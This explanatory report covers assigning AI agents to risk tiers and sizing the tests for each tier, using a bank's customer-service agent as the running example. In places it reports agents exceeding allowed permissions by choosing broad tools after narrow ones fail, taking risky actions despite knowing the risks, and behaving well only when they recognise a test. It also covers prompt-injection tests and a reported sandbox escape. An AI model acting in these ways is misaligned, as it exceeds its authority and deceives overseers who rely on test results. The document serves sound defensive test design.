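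All these formulas do arithmetic on rankings. An impact of 10 is worse than an impact of 5, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, so a cut-off such as 28.5 is more precise than the judgements that go into it. AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for security risks in agents, includes a caveat about the difference between ordinal scales, which only rank, and interval scales.

### Autonomy as a second axis

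The bank can avoid some of these problems by recording autonomy separately. In the Agent Reliability Profile, Hsu and colleagues define five autonomy tiers by what the agent does and by who takes over when it can't continue. The examples below apply these tiers to the bank.

| Tier | Role of the agent | Who takes over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, and a person does the work | Nobody needs to, since a person is already in charge | Summarises an account for an employee |
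| T1 | Helps with single actions when a person asks | The person, continuously | Drafts one email on request |
| T2 | Carries out several steps, and a person approves every material action | The person, continuously | Prepares refunds and wires for approval |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or at set warning signs | The person, after a handoff | Resolves complaints and passes on unusual ones |
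| T4 | Works within fixed limits without approval, while software blocks everything else | The system, which moves to a tested safe state | Refunds small fees on its own |

A deployment with unspecified limits or fallback gets the status U, for "unprofiled". The bank then has to fix the gap, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

These tiers don't rank agents by danger. Hsu and colleagues point out that a well-built T4 agent with a tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent that hands over to an unreliable person. After watching the agent succeed for weeks, that person may be slow to react when it asks for help. The tier depends on how people behave, so an agent whose actions people routinely approve without reading counts as T3 even if it is configured as T2.

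Feng and colleagues define their five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and can take over the agent's part. At level 3 the agent leads and the user is a consultant, who gives feedback but can't take direct control. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a credential or is about to do something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the logs and press an emergency stop.

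The two scales can't be converted by matching the numbers. If the bank agent asks an employee to approve wires but sends refunds and emails on its own, Feng and colleagues would place it at level 4. It doesn't qualify for T2, which would require the employee to approve the refunds and emails too. The role names can also mislead. *Defining AI Agents* lists a scale on which the AI is the "consultant" at level 2, giving substantial help only when a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent is in charge.

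Both scales give the bank agent one autonomy level, although its actions receive different amounts of supervision. If the bank used the wire approvals to set the level, it would overlook the unsupervised refunds. It is safer to base the level on the least supervised action that could do serious harm, or to record each action's supervision separately.

Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level, called assisted evaluation. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, they repeat the tasks with a user who can only approve or reject, then with one who can also advise, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. Confirming level 1 takes five rounds if testers start from level 5, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting from the level the agent is expected to have. An outside body could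 use the results to certify the highest level at which the agent may operate.

The method has a drawback for a bank because it mixes autonomy with competence. An agent that needs more help only because it is bad at the task would get a lower autonomy level and, where tiers are based on autonomy, a less demanding tier.

### Can an autonomous reader be safer than a supervised payer?

Hsu and colleagues claim that a fully autonomous read-only agent poses less risk than an assistant that drafts a wire for one-click approval, but they make this claim about the action axis alone. Because actions and autonomy are on separate axes, the bank can examine the claim.

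The scoring rules don't settle whether the claim is right. The formula in *Recursive Governance* supports it by giving a fully autonomous agent with one internal read-only tool and an impact of 1 a lower score than an assistant with one wire-transfer tool whose every action needs approval. The agent scores 3.2, while the assistant scores 5 if its impact is 5 and 8 if its impact is 10. But these scores all fall in the lowest tier. Under ARC, both systems are high-risk, the agent because it is fully autonomous and the assistant because wire transfers are irreversible. The agent would be high-risk under ARC even if it only read public exchange rates, and so would Feng and colleagues' example of an agent that runs a calculator all day unsupervised.

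The claim is clearly right for the exchange-rate reader, which can directly do nothing worse than report a wrong number, whereas the wire assistant can send money to a stranger after one click. Feng and colleagues add support by arguing that if a user can let an agent go ahead with a simple approval, its risk is similar to that of an agent that needs no approval. A quick click may therefore make the wire assistant only slightly safer than an agent that sends wires by itself.

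The claim is much weaker for an agent that reads every customer's account and talks to the public. A planted instruction could make it disclose thousands of records before anyone noticed, while the wire assistant can send only as many wires as an employee approves. Hsu and colleagues accept that sensitive data can raise a read-only agent's risk considerably. Alongside the autonomy tier, they record data sensitivity, reversibility, the effect on customers and markets, the number and range of people affected, whether the set of tools is fixed, and who is accountable for the whole system. They don't say how to combine these into one tier, so the bank has to decide. It could reasonably put both the account reader and the wire assistant in a high tier but test them for different failures.

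### Risk before and after controls

Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, which exists before any controls, from residual risk, which remains after them. Schemes for agents often mix the two. Narayanan and Nagaraj call R an inherent score, although human approval lowers it. In ARC, human oversight and restricted outputs reduce the scores for autonomy and data egress. OWASP's AIVSS includes a mitigation factor in its calculation.

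The Cloud Security Alliance presents this as an advantage, because small improvements in guardrails or permissions can reduce the score substantially. Teams then have a reason to add controls, and the score is closer to the bank's actual risk. If the tier ignored controls, limiting an agent to tiny refunds would not lower its tier.

If an untested control lowers an agent's tier, and the lower tier requires less testing, the bank may never discover that the control is broken. Hsu and colleagues avoid this by listing controls on a separate axis and testing whether each one exists and works. For example, a claim about controls fails if the documents describe a control that is missing from the running system.

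The bank can also distinguish between removing a permission and supervising its use. If the bank has confirmed that the agent's credential can't release wires, wires don't belong in the assessment. If the agent can still prepare wires and an employee approves them, the bank should choose tests as though the approval might fail. Once the employee has caught deliberately wrong requests in a test, the bank can take the approval into account when deciding how widely to deploy the agent.

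### Who does the scoring

A tier is useful only if different people would assign the same one. Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a main limitation of ARC and don't report how often raters agree. Their own scoring of transaction agents shows the problem. They describe these agents as able to execute purchases and payments, but give the typical one a 1 for action authority, the score for read-only or advisory agents, which makes it medium-risk. As their scale is worded, full authority to execute transactions scores 3, which would make the agent high-risk.

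Such disagreements matter more when an agent's worst property determines its tier. Suppose an agent deserves no 3s, and a rater has a 5% chance of wrongly giving one on each of the twelve properties. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false 3 is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. These errors are on the safe side, but they put even more agents in the top tier. Averaging the scores would reduce the effect of most false 3s, but also of the 3s an agent deserves.

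The nearest measurement of rater agreement comes from *AURA-Eval* (2026), which evaluates how agents act when a task involves risk. Human raters judged the safety of actions in 84 samples and agreed 88.9% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.759, above the common minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. The raters used instructions that the researchers had refined over several rounds, and they judged what an agent had done. Assigning a tier is probably harder because it requires imagining what an agent could do. Hsu and colleagues have not yet tested agreement on either their autonomy tiers or their action classes.

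Raters may also have a reason to score low. In *Recursive Governance*, the head of the business line that uses the agent sets the impact score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it. With an autonomy of 4, the bank agent scores 31.2 and is in the highest tier. If the business line lowers the impact from 10 to 8, the score falls to 26.4 and the agent moves to the middle tier. Promising a daily log review has a similar effect. The countersignature helps only if the risk officer or delegate knows enough about the agent to object.

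Hsu and colleagues expect both banks and vendors to prefer favourable classifications. To counter this, they propose classifying by evidence, such as credentials and approval logs, and treating a claim without evidence as unprofiled. They plan to test in pilots whether this is enough. A bank can also have someone outside the business line do the scoring, and record the reason for any score close to a cut-off.

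None of these scoring rules comes with results from real deployments. Liu and colleagues scored typical profiles instead of specific systems. Narayanan and Nagaraj ran a simulation with 17 invented agents and synthetic data, and chose the cap on T for that simulation. Feng and colleagues' levels and the Profile's tiers are proposals. ExxonMobil has assigned its autonomy levels to two working systems, which is the closest any of these schemes comes to a practical test. Nobody has yet shown that agents in higher tiers cause more or worse incidents under any of these schemes.

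### Groups of agents

Under ARC, a system of several agents takes the highest tier of any member, because a high-risk agent can spread its effects to the others. If the look-up agent works with a wire agent, both are high-risk.

This is sensible for the agents that supply information to the wire agent. A look-up agent that provides payee details needs careful testing even if it can only read, since a wrong account number from it could redirect a payment. The case is weaker for an agent that only formats a report after the wire has gone out. It can't affect the payment, so its own tier is enough unless the report leads to some other serious action.

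The rule can also be too lenient, because agents that combine their actions may be more dangerous as a group than the highest-tier member is alone. The bank should therefore classify the group by the worst action its members can complete together. This also removes the incentive to split one high-tier agent into several that look harmless.

Narayanan and Nagaraj let each agent keep its own tier and instead track how one agent's failure affects the others. If an agent fails validation, the system blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In their simulation, a trading agent's failure blocked six others and left ten running. One of the six was a report formatter with a score of only 4.8. Penalties for the failed and blocked agents it depended on raised its combined score to 29.8, above the cut-off for the highest tier. Its tier didn't change, because the tier is based on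 the harm the agent itself could do, while the combined score shows how badly a failure elsewhere has affected it.

Companies that run thousands of agents on a shared platform can't easily score each one by hand. Hsu and colleagues propose that these companies write a separate Profile for the platform, which sets a ceiling on the autonomy and the actions of every agent built there. Software has to enforce the ceiling, since a written policy wouldn't stop an agent from exceeding it. Much of each agent's own Profile can then come automatically from the platform's records. But all the agents rely on the same ceiling, so a single agent that gets past it invalidates the Profiles of all the others.

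## What each tier must be tested for

A tier is useful only if it changes what an organisation tests. Aviation has tied testing to consequences for decades, and its software standard, DO-178C, shows how a level can determine which checks are required.

### The aviation model

RTCA, a US non-profit that develops aviation standards, published DO-178C in 2011. Regulators accept it as a way to show that software is fit to fly. Engineers first work out the worst thing that could happen if the software failed. This consequence sets the software's level. The level then sets the number of objectives, how many of them need an independent check, and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. The tables in the standard's annex give these counts:

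| Level | Worst consequence of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | Code the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | 30 | Every condition, shown to affect the decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, in both directions |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

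An objective is something the developer must demonstrate, such as that the code meets its detailed requirements. Independence means that someone other than the author does the check. Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but it requires independence for 25 more. Most of the extra rigour at level A therefore comes from who does the checking and how complete the tests are.

To see how the coverage rules differ, suppose a program pays a refund if the amount is at most $50 and the account belongs to the customer who is asking. One successful refund runs every statement, which is enough for level C. Level B also requires a refused refund, so that the decision goes both ways. Level A requires three tests: one where both conditions hold, one where only the amount is too high, and one where only the account is wrong. The third test would catch a program that never checks the account,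 which level B's two tests could miss.

Code coverage has no direct equivalent for a language-model agent. A model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and much the same code runs whether it is explaining opening hours or preparing a wire transfer for a fraudster. A single prompt could run nearly all of it and reveal almost nothing about the agent. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, concludes that exhaustive testing is generally infeasible because inputs, tool states and sequences of steps can combine in an open-ended number of ways. It recommends choosing scenarios by risk, including typical cases, boundary cases, foreseeable misuse and rare failures with serious consequences.

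The bank can test the ordinary software around the model, such as a refund cap in its payment system, as thoroughly as any other program. It can't do the same for a cap that exists only as an instruction to the model. For the agent as a whole, Hsu and colleagues propose a coverage record, which lists the conditions, actions, consequences and safeguards that the tests included and flags the gaps. The record shows how much of their own list the testers got through, but not what share of the agent's possible behaviour they have seen.

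### What different tests can reveal

Testers can check permissions without running the model by using the agent's credentials to try each operation themselves, including those the agent isn't supposed to perform. The number of operations is limited, so this test can come closer to full coverage than any other. It would have shown PocketOS that a token for managing web domains could also delete its database. But it doesn't show how the agent will use the permissions it is meant to have.

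To test task success, testers give the agent realistic jobs and compare the result with the correct one. They should check the account records, not the agent's summary of what it did. They also need to examine the steps in between, because the bank agent might refund the right fee after opening three other customers' accounts. Burugupalli and colleagues therefore validate the whole sequence of steps as well as the final output. In one of their examples, a convincing ranking of hospitals for a clinical trial is misleading because one component didn't pass the sites' current capacity to the next.

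Testers check for prohibited actions by giving the agent a reason to take one. For example, a customer could plead for an $80 refund, which the bank agent might grant as two refunds of $40. Testers should record attempts separately from completed actions. If the payment system blocks an attempt, the agent's judgement failed but the control worked; if the money goes out, both failed.

To test whether an agent follows hidden instructions, testers plant them in every source that outsiders can write to, such as emails, attachments and payment references. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites an early benchmark with 1,054 such cases, in which an agent built on GPT-4 followed the planted instructions about a quarter of the time. That model is now old, so we can infer little about current agents from this figure. Passing such a test shows only that the agent resisted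 the attacks the testers tried, and a real attacker can keep trying new ones.

Some failures appear only when something else goes wrong. For example, a refund request may time out after the money has moved, and an agent that retries without checking will pay twice. Testers can simulate timeouts, missing records and contradictory data to see whether the agent checks before it repeats an action.

Testers can also send requests from outside the agent's domain, such as a question to the bank agent about a dead customer's estate. Hsu and colleagues call the ability to notice such cases and stop "boundary detection". They distinguish it from following a rule about when to ask for help, because there may be no rule for the case.

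To test safe stopping, testers interrupt the agent after each step and examine what it leaves behind. If the bank agent stops after refunding a fee but before writing the case note, the next employee may refund the fee again. Syed and colleagues argue that the time allowed for stopping should depend on the fastest credible way the agent could do harm, so an emergency stop that takes a minute is too slow if a wire transfer leaves in ten seconds.

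A rollback test carries out an action, undoes it and compares the result with the original state. Such a test could have revealed that PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume as the data. The test should also cover effects outside the system, such as sent emails, which restoring the bank's records won't undo.

These tests measure different things, so Hsu and colleagues report a separate result for each instead of one combined score. A bank agent that completes 99% of its jobs but sometimes follows planted instructions needs different fixes from one that resists every attack but makes arithmetic mistakes.

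### Asserted, validated and verified claims

Test results also depend on who produced them. The Agent Reliability Profile has three assurance levels, which show how strong and how independent the evidence behind a claim is:

- **Level 1, asserted.** The institution compiles the Profile from its documents and system settings, and a named owner signs it. Nobody runs the agent.
- **Level 2, validated.** The institution tests the agent in its own environment.
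- **Level 3, verified.** A qualified independent assessor runs the tests and signs a report.

Even Level 1 can reveal problems, because the software that compiles the Profile compares the written policy with the actual settings. Level 1 can't show how the agent behaves, though. Hsu and colleagues want it to require few enough resources that a bank can cover every agent it has.

The Profile has a separate label for agents that an independent assessor has tested in a shared reference environment, using hidden scenarios that change over time. The shared environment makes results comparable between institutions, but it differs from any one bank's systems, so the label doesn't raise the agent's assurance level.

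An institution can reach different levels for autonomy (T), setting (O), actions (A) and controls (C). The headline level is the lowest of the four:

L_headline = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

Suppose an outside assessor has tested the bank agent's actions and controls, the bank has tested its autonomy, and the description of its setting comes only from documents. Actions and controls are then at level 3, autonomy is at level 2 and setting is at level 1, so the headline level is 1. Using the worst value makes more sense here than it did for assigning tiers, because the Profile is a claim that the agent is reliable within all four limits at once, and that claim is only as well supported as its weakest part. Readers can still see the four separate levels.

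However, the levels differ more in the independence of the testing than in its depth. The outside assessor at Level 3 uses the same testing tool and meets the same requirements as the institution at Level 2, so if the scenarios are too easy at Level 2, they are still too easy at Level 3. DO-178C avoids this by raising the coverage requirement along with the independence.

Floors partly make up for this. A floor is a pass-or-fail condition that good results elsewhere can't offset, and an agent that fails a safety floor doesn't get a Profile. Hsu and colleagues say institutions should set the floors before testing begins, which stops a team from lowering a threshold after seeing the results.

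### The coding agent

Hsu and colleagues illustrate the Profile with the coding agent from their action lists. The claim is that the agent is reliable at autonomy tier T2, where a person approves every material action. The claim covers internal software development and four kinds of action: reading, analysing, drafting and opening pull requests. It depends on three controls: human approval before merging, a narrow access token and complete logs.

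Each part of the claim suggests a test, although the draft doesn't spell them out:

| Part of the claim | A test that could disprove it |
|---|---|
| A person approves material actions | Check the approval logs for reviewers who accept everything within seconds |
| The agent stays within internal development | Assign it a change to a customer-facing system and see whether it stops |
| It only reads, analyses, drafts and opens pull requests | Plant a comment in the code telling it to read a secret key |
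| The access token is narrow | Try to merge a change using the token directly |
| The logs are complete | Compare them with the code repository's own records |

The example sets three minimum requirements. The agent must not attempt any catastrophic action during the tests, it must notice often enough when it has left its domain, and it must not leave a tool in an unrecoverable state. The Profile is valid for one month or until the model, tools or controls change materially, whichever comes first.

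Two of these floors are still too vague to apply, because the example gives no number for the boundary-detection threshold and doesn't define "catastrophic". If the agent tried to merge a harmless change and the token blocked it, the action would be prohibited but hardly catastrophic, so testers could disagree about whether the agent had failed. The draft's other example, an agent that reviews alerts about possible financial crime, has clearer floors. That agent fails if it attempts to close a case, file a report or contact a customer, or if it invents a fact in something it drafts.

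A bank also can't look up which assurance level its coding or wire-transfer agent needs. The Profile specifies how to describe the evidence for an agent, but not how much evidence is enough. Hsu and colleagues suggest Levels 1 and 2 for lower-risk agents and Level 3 for higher-risk ones, but they leave the requirement to the institution, a standards body or a regulator. They list the link between risk and assurance level as an open research question.

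### Two schemes that scale evidence with risk

VITAL, by researchers at AstraZeneca, NVIDIA, IQVIA and the University of California, Irvine, does link risk to evidence. It calculates a score before taking controls into account:

R = A × M_reversibility × M_transparency × M_patient

A is the agent's base risk, from 1 for an agent that retrieves information to 10 for one that changes its own behaviour over time. The multipliers for reversibility and transparency run from 1 to 1.5, and the one for patient impact runs from 1 to 3. Scores below 5 are low, and the moderate, high and very high categories start at 5, 10 and 20. Scores above 35 are critical.

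An agent's base risk depends on what it could plausibly reach if its controls failed, not only on what its official workflow allows. Burugupalli and colleagues treat human review as a control that needs its own test, which largely prevents an untested approval step from lowering the agent's tier.

They apply the formula to four agents. The first two are AstraZeneca systems, and the other two are illustrations.

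| Agent | Score | Category | Some of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks sites for a clinical trial | 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1 = 6.9 | Moderate | Comparison with past decisions, missing or conflicting data, expert review |
| Analyses disease and treatment data | 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10 | High | Repeated runs, reference results, prompt injection, attempts to escape the sandbox |
| Forecasts enrolment and suggests remedies | 6 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 11.7 | High | Forecasts checked against past data, false and missed alerts, incomplete reports |
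| Compares possible trial designs | 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 30.4 | Very high | Independent checks of calculation tools, sensitivity to assumptions, broken constraints |

The tests depend more on the agent's task than on its tier. For example, the list for the data-analysis agent includes prompt injection, but the list for the riskier trial-design agent doesn't. Burugupalli and colleagues recommend adversarial tests for higher-risk agents in general, so the omission may not be deliberate. But a team that copied the closest example could miss an important test.

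The categories also depend on multipliers that Burugupalli and colleagues call illustrative. When they tried multipliers with smaller differences between levels, three of the four agents moved down a category. The site-ranking agent still scored lowest and the trial-design agent highest, so the formula is more reliable for identifying the extremes than for choosing which tests an agent in the middle needs.

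VITAL rates an agent at least very high, whatever its score, if it affects direct patient care or takes safety-critical actions, and critical if it can also carry out actions by itself. A bank could adapt this rule by replacing patient impact with financial harm. Its agent might get 7 for carrying out approved kinds of action, multiplied by 1.5 because wires are hard to reverse and by 1 for transparency. With the maximum harm multiplier of 3, the agent would score 31.5, which is very high, but the rule would raise it to critical. With a harm multiplier of 1.5, it would score only 15.75, so the result depends largely on how serious the bank considers a misdirected wire.

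Syed and colleagues take a simpler approach in their Trustworthy Agent Development Lifecycle, which has four tiers and no formula:

- Critical agents, which could cause irreversible harm, need a formal safety analysis, attacks by an independent team and, where the law requires it, a regulator's approval. A person must be able to step in before the harm becomes irreversible.
- High-tier agents, which could cause significant but recoverable harm, need extensive structured tests and documented oversight.
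- Moderate-tier agents need standard evaluations and automated monitoring.
- Low-tier agents need only a light self-assessment.

The lifecycle has six phases: specification, design, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. Each ends with conditions the agent has to meet. To leave evaluation, for example, it must have no unresolved critical failures, and a responsible person must have accepted the remaining risks.

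These tiers are easy to understand but hard to apply consistently, because they combine consequences with examples of industries and tasks. Managing financial accounts is an example of the high tier, yet a wire transfer may be irreversible, which is the definition of the critical tier. The worked example, an agent that drafts clinical notes for a physician to approve, has the same problem. Syed and colleagues place it in the critical tier because it works in healthcare, but they also list "human-reviewed drafting" as an example of the low tier. Depending on which description a hospital chose, the agent would need either independent attacks or a self-assessment.

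No evidence yet shows that either scheme catches more failures than ordinary testing. Syed and colleagues state that nobody has validated theirs. Burugupalli and colleagues plan to study three to five agents in at least two organisations over 12 to 18 months. They may measure whether independent assessors choose the same tier and what share of prespecified failures the tests find.

### A table of tests by tier

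The following table combines ideas from the Profile, VITAL and the lifecycle, and bases its tiers on the worst action an agent can take. None of the three contains this table, and nobody has tested it. Each tier includes the tests in the rows above it.

| Tier | What the agent can do | Tests to add | Who should run them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Read data that isn't sensitive, or draft for a person | Permission checks, task success | The team that owns the agent |
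| 2 | Make internal changes that the organisation can undo | Tool failures, requests outside the domain, rollback | The owning team, using floors set beforehand |
| 3 | Contact outsiders, make cancellable transactions or read sensitive data | Attempts at prohibited actions, harmful combinations of actions, safe stopping | Staff outside the owning team |
| 4 (highest) | Move money, file with a regulator, change access or direct other agents | Attacks by specialists, failures of each control in turn, a full rehearsal of the irreversible action | An independent assessor |

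Every tier needs permission checks because an agent's tier depends on what its permissions allow. If a supposedly read-only agent has a login that can also delete records, it is in the wrong tier. The table omits tests for hidden instructions because the need for them depends on what the agent reads. Any agent that processes material from outsiders needs them, even in the lowest tier.

The bank's customer-service agent is in tier 4 because it can send wire transfers. If the bank removed that permission and could cancel mistaken refunds, the agent would move to tier 3. The bank would still need to test whether the agent leaks customer records, but would no longer need to rehearse a wire transfer. The number of times to run each test depends on how rare a failure the bank needs to rule out.

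### Why asking the model isn't enough

Two experiments suggest that a model's answers about what it would do are a poor guide to its actions as an agent. A bank could save a lot of work by simply asking the model whether an agent should wire money to an unverified account, but a sensible answer may not show what the agent would actually do.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, compared models' knowledge of risks with their behaviour. They ran agents through simulated tasks, collected 934 records of what the agents did and narrowed these down to 328 distinct cases in which an agent had taken a risky action. They then turned each case into three tests:

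| Test | What the model had to do | Share of cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Say whether a short description of the action was risky | Over 98% |
| Identification | Say whether the full record of an agent's steps was risky | 60.3–88.4% |
| Action | Continue the task from just before the risky step | 4.8–25.6% |

A typical description might involve an agent deleting files to free up disk space without checking whether they were important. The models nearly always recognised the danger, but they usually did something risky too when they had to free up the space themselves. The gap between identifying risks and avoiding them was not clearly smaller in more capable models.

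The low pass rates don't mean that agents usually act dangerously, because Tang and colleagues chose cases in which an agent had already gone wrong. An action passed only if another language model gave it the highest safety score. In the first two tests, the correct answer was always "risky", so a model that called everything risky would have passed both. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old now. The experiment is useful mainly because it used the same cases for all three tests and got very different results.

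When Tang and colleagues had a separate copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet review each action the model proposed, the pass rate rose from 18.3% to 79.6%. An agent's knowledge of risk can therefore support a control, but the control also needs testing because some failures remained.

A later experiment by Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), reported in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested eleven newer models on ordinary tasks and found that six often chose unnecessarily powerful tools. The researchers gave each model 544 simulated tasks and six tools per task, three with narrow permissions and three with broad ones. Any of the six could do the job, so a model had no good reason to choose a broad tool. Human reviewers and two language models checked this, and one of those two models, GPT-5.2, was also among the eleven tested. The researchers also made the narrow tools fail temporarily, with faults such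 as connection errors, and gave the model up to five turns.

Models used a broad tool while they still had an untried narrow one in anywhere from under 10% of tasks (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5) to 64.9% (Qwen3-8B). Failures of narrow tools made a large difference. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool first in only five tasks, but turned to one in 13 more after one narrow tool had failed and in 35 more after two had failed.

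A connection error is no reason to use more authority, although this behaviour is partly understandable because a person might also lose patience after two failures. If the bank's refund tool timed out, an agent that behaved the same way might return a $35 fee by wire transfer. A test in which every tool worked would probably miss this, which is a good reason to include tool failures from tier 2 upwards.

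The experiment also shows why a bank can't rely on tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. Yang and colleagues trained two smaller models with an existing method that teaches agents to refuse. On a benchmark of harmful tasks, the models' harm scores fell from 67.4% to 10.5% and from 41.9% to 6.7%. Their use of unnecessarily broad tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. A model can get better at refusing harmful requests without getting better at choosing the right tool for legitimate ones.

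Both experiments used simulated tools, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments have more tools and longer tasks, so the exact rates may not apply to any particular bank agent. But the results support testing the deployed agent's actions, and they give a bank little reason to accept a model's answers as a substitute for those tests.

### Making tests realistic

A test can also mislead if it differs too much from the agent's real work. Hsu and colleagues propose reporting with every result how closely the test matched the deployment in tools, data, policies, permissions, response times, failures and the people covered. A bank agent that does well with ten tidy customer records may do worse with thousands that contain duplicates, old addresses and joint accounts.

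Models may also recognise a test from details such as a customer called "Test User", an account with no history or a suspiciously convenient password. A model that recognises the test might behave more carefully than it would with real customers, or less carefully if it infers that its actions have no real effects. Either way, the result would be wrong, and the bank wouldn't know whether it overstated or understated the model's caution.

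Nobody has a reliable solution to the problem of agents that behave well only during evaluation. Hsu and colleagues list it among their open questions, and Syed and colleagues describe detecting such agents as largely unsolved. A bank can make tests harder to recognise by using realistic records with the personal details changed and by replacing scenarios regularly. It can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour at work. If the agent asks for help in 10% of test cases but only 1% of similar real ones, the test results probably don't predict how it behaves at work.

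Permission checks work the same way whether or not the model treats a situation as a test. A payment system that rejects every wire transfer from the agent's login will do so in either case. For the most serious actions, technical limits therefore provide stronger evidence of safety than good behaviour does.

Irreversible actions are the hardest to test realistically, since the bank can't send real customers' money to the wrong accounts as a test. It needs a copy of the payment system that accepts the same requests, applies the same limits and returns the same errors, but moves no money. The bank should separately test whether employees catch bad requests, using an approval screen that looks the same as the real one. The rehearsal should continue after the simulated wire is sent, to show how long staff take to notice a mistake and whether they know how to request a recall.

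The agent's credentials in the copy should give it the same powers it has in the live system, but they must not work outside the copy. The rehearsal therefore can't show whether the live credentials are set up correctly, so the bank has to check those separately, for example by reviewing the permissions in the live system and trying a small transfer between two of its own accounts.

The copy must also be secure enough to contain the agent. Burugupalli and colleagues recommend validating the test environment, its network connections and its credentials as part of the system, and cite the July 2026 escape into Hugging Face's systems as one reason. They also recommend treating a test that switches off normal safeguards as a separate use with its own risks. For example, if the bank removes the wire limit to see how far its agent would go, the test may need stronger containment than the live agent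 does.

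## How many test runs a tier needs

An agent can act differently on the same request, so one successful run shows only that it can do the job. Hsu and colleagues suggest more runs where results vary or mistakes have greater consequences, but they leave the number to each test plan. A bank can calculate the number once it has decided how rare a failure must be.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the bank wants to show that its customer-service agent gets fewer than 1% of refunds wrong. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99ⁿ chance of passing n tests in a row, which is just under 5% for 299 tests. If the bank's agent passes all 299, the bank can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%, meaning that an agent with a failure rate of 1% or higher would pass them all less than one time in twenty.

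For a failure rate p, the bank needs the smallest n for which (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, n is about 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes the method as well established, especially in mechanical and electrical engineering, where a single test can be very expensive. The 95% is the chance that the test rejects an agent that fails 1% of the time, so if the bank tested 100 such agents, about five would pass.

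If the agent fails once in 299 runs, the bank can only claim that the failure rate is below about 1.6%. To show that the rate is below 1% with one failure allowed, the bank needs 473 runs, and it has to choose that plan before testing starts. If it extends the test from 299 to 473 runs only because a failure turned up, an agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If the bank fixes the fault, it has to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

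Good agents often fail this test too. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 runs. The bank can instead plan to estimate the rate within a margin d. The formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which deals with testing AI systems for the conditions they will meet in use, implies

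n = z² × p̂ / d²

where p̂ is the expected failure rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the bank expects a rate of 0.5% and wants a margin of half a percentage point, it needs about 770 runs and can expect around four failures. The formula is an approximation that works best with large samples, so it is less reliable when failures are this few.

If the bank does fewer runs, it may not learn whether the agent is good enough. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing agents after changes, has a third verdict for this case, "inconclusive". In its example, the agent must succeed at least 85% of the time. After 50 runs, the lower end of the confidence interval is 78.9%, so the agent has neither passed nor failed.

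### From a loss budget to a number of runs

To choose p, the bank can start from the money it is prepared to lose. Let L be the loss it will accept in a month, N the number of actions a month and s the harm from one failure. The expected monthly loss is N × p × s. To keep this within L, the failure rate can be at most

p = L / (N × s)

and the number of tests without a failure is therefore about

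n = 3 × N × s / L

The table applies this to the bank agent with a budget of $1,000 a month for each class of action. All the inputs are invented.

| Action | Number a month | Harm per failure | Tolerable failure rate | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case notes | 20,000 | $1 | 5% | About 60 |
| Refunds | 2,000 | $50 | 1% | About 300 |
| Wire transfers | 200 | $20,000 | 0.025% | About 12,000 |

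The wires need 200 times as many tests as the notes, although the agent writes 100 notes for every wire it sends. If the bank can cancel mistaken refunds, these actions belong in tiers 2, 3 and 4 of the test table above. But the results don't give a fixed number of tests for each tier, because the number depends on how often the agent takes the action. A smaller bank that sends 20 wires a month would need only about 1,200 tests. An organisation could set a loss budget and a confidence level for each tier, then calculate the number of test runs from each agent's volume.

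An average monthly loss can hide the size of a single loss. At the tolerable rate, the bank would misdirect one wire every 20 months and lose $20,000 at once. If the bank can't accept a loss that large, it needs a smaller budget or a limit on wire size. The formula also treats every failed wire as equally costly, but one misdirected payment of $2 million could cost more than 99 typical ones combined.

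Twelve thousand runs are feasible in a simulator. At two minutes each, they take 400 hours on one copy of the agent or 20 hours on 20 copies. Checking the results may take longer, though software can compare the payee and amount with the correct ones. If the checker misses half of all failures, twice as many runs are needed.

### Average success and repeated success

If each test is run several times, the results can be reported as the average success rate or as the share of tests the agent passed every time. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing company agents, uses the second, stricter measure to decide whether an agent is ready for release. It is called pass^k, where k is the number of attempts at each test. The similar-looking pass@k counts a test as passed if any attempt succeeds, so it measures what the agent can do at its best.

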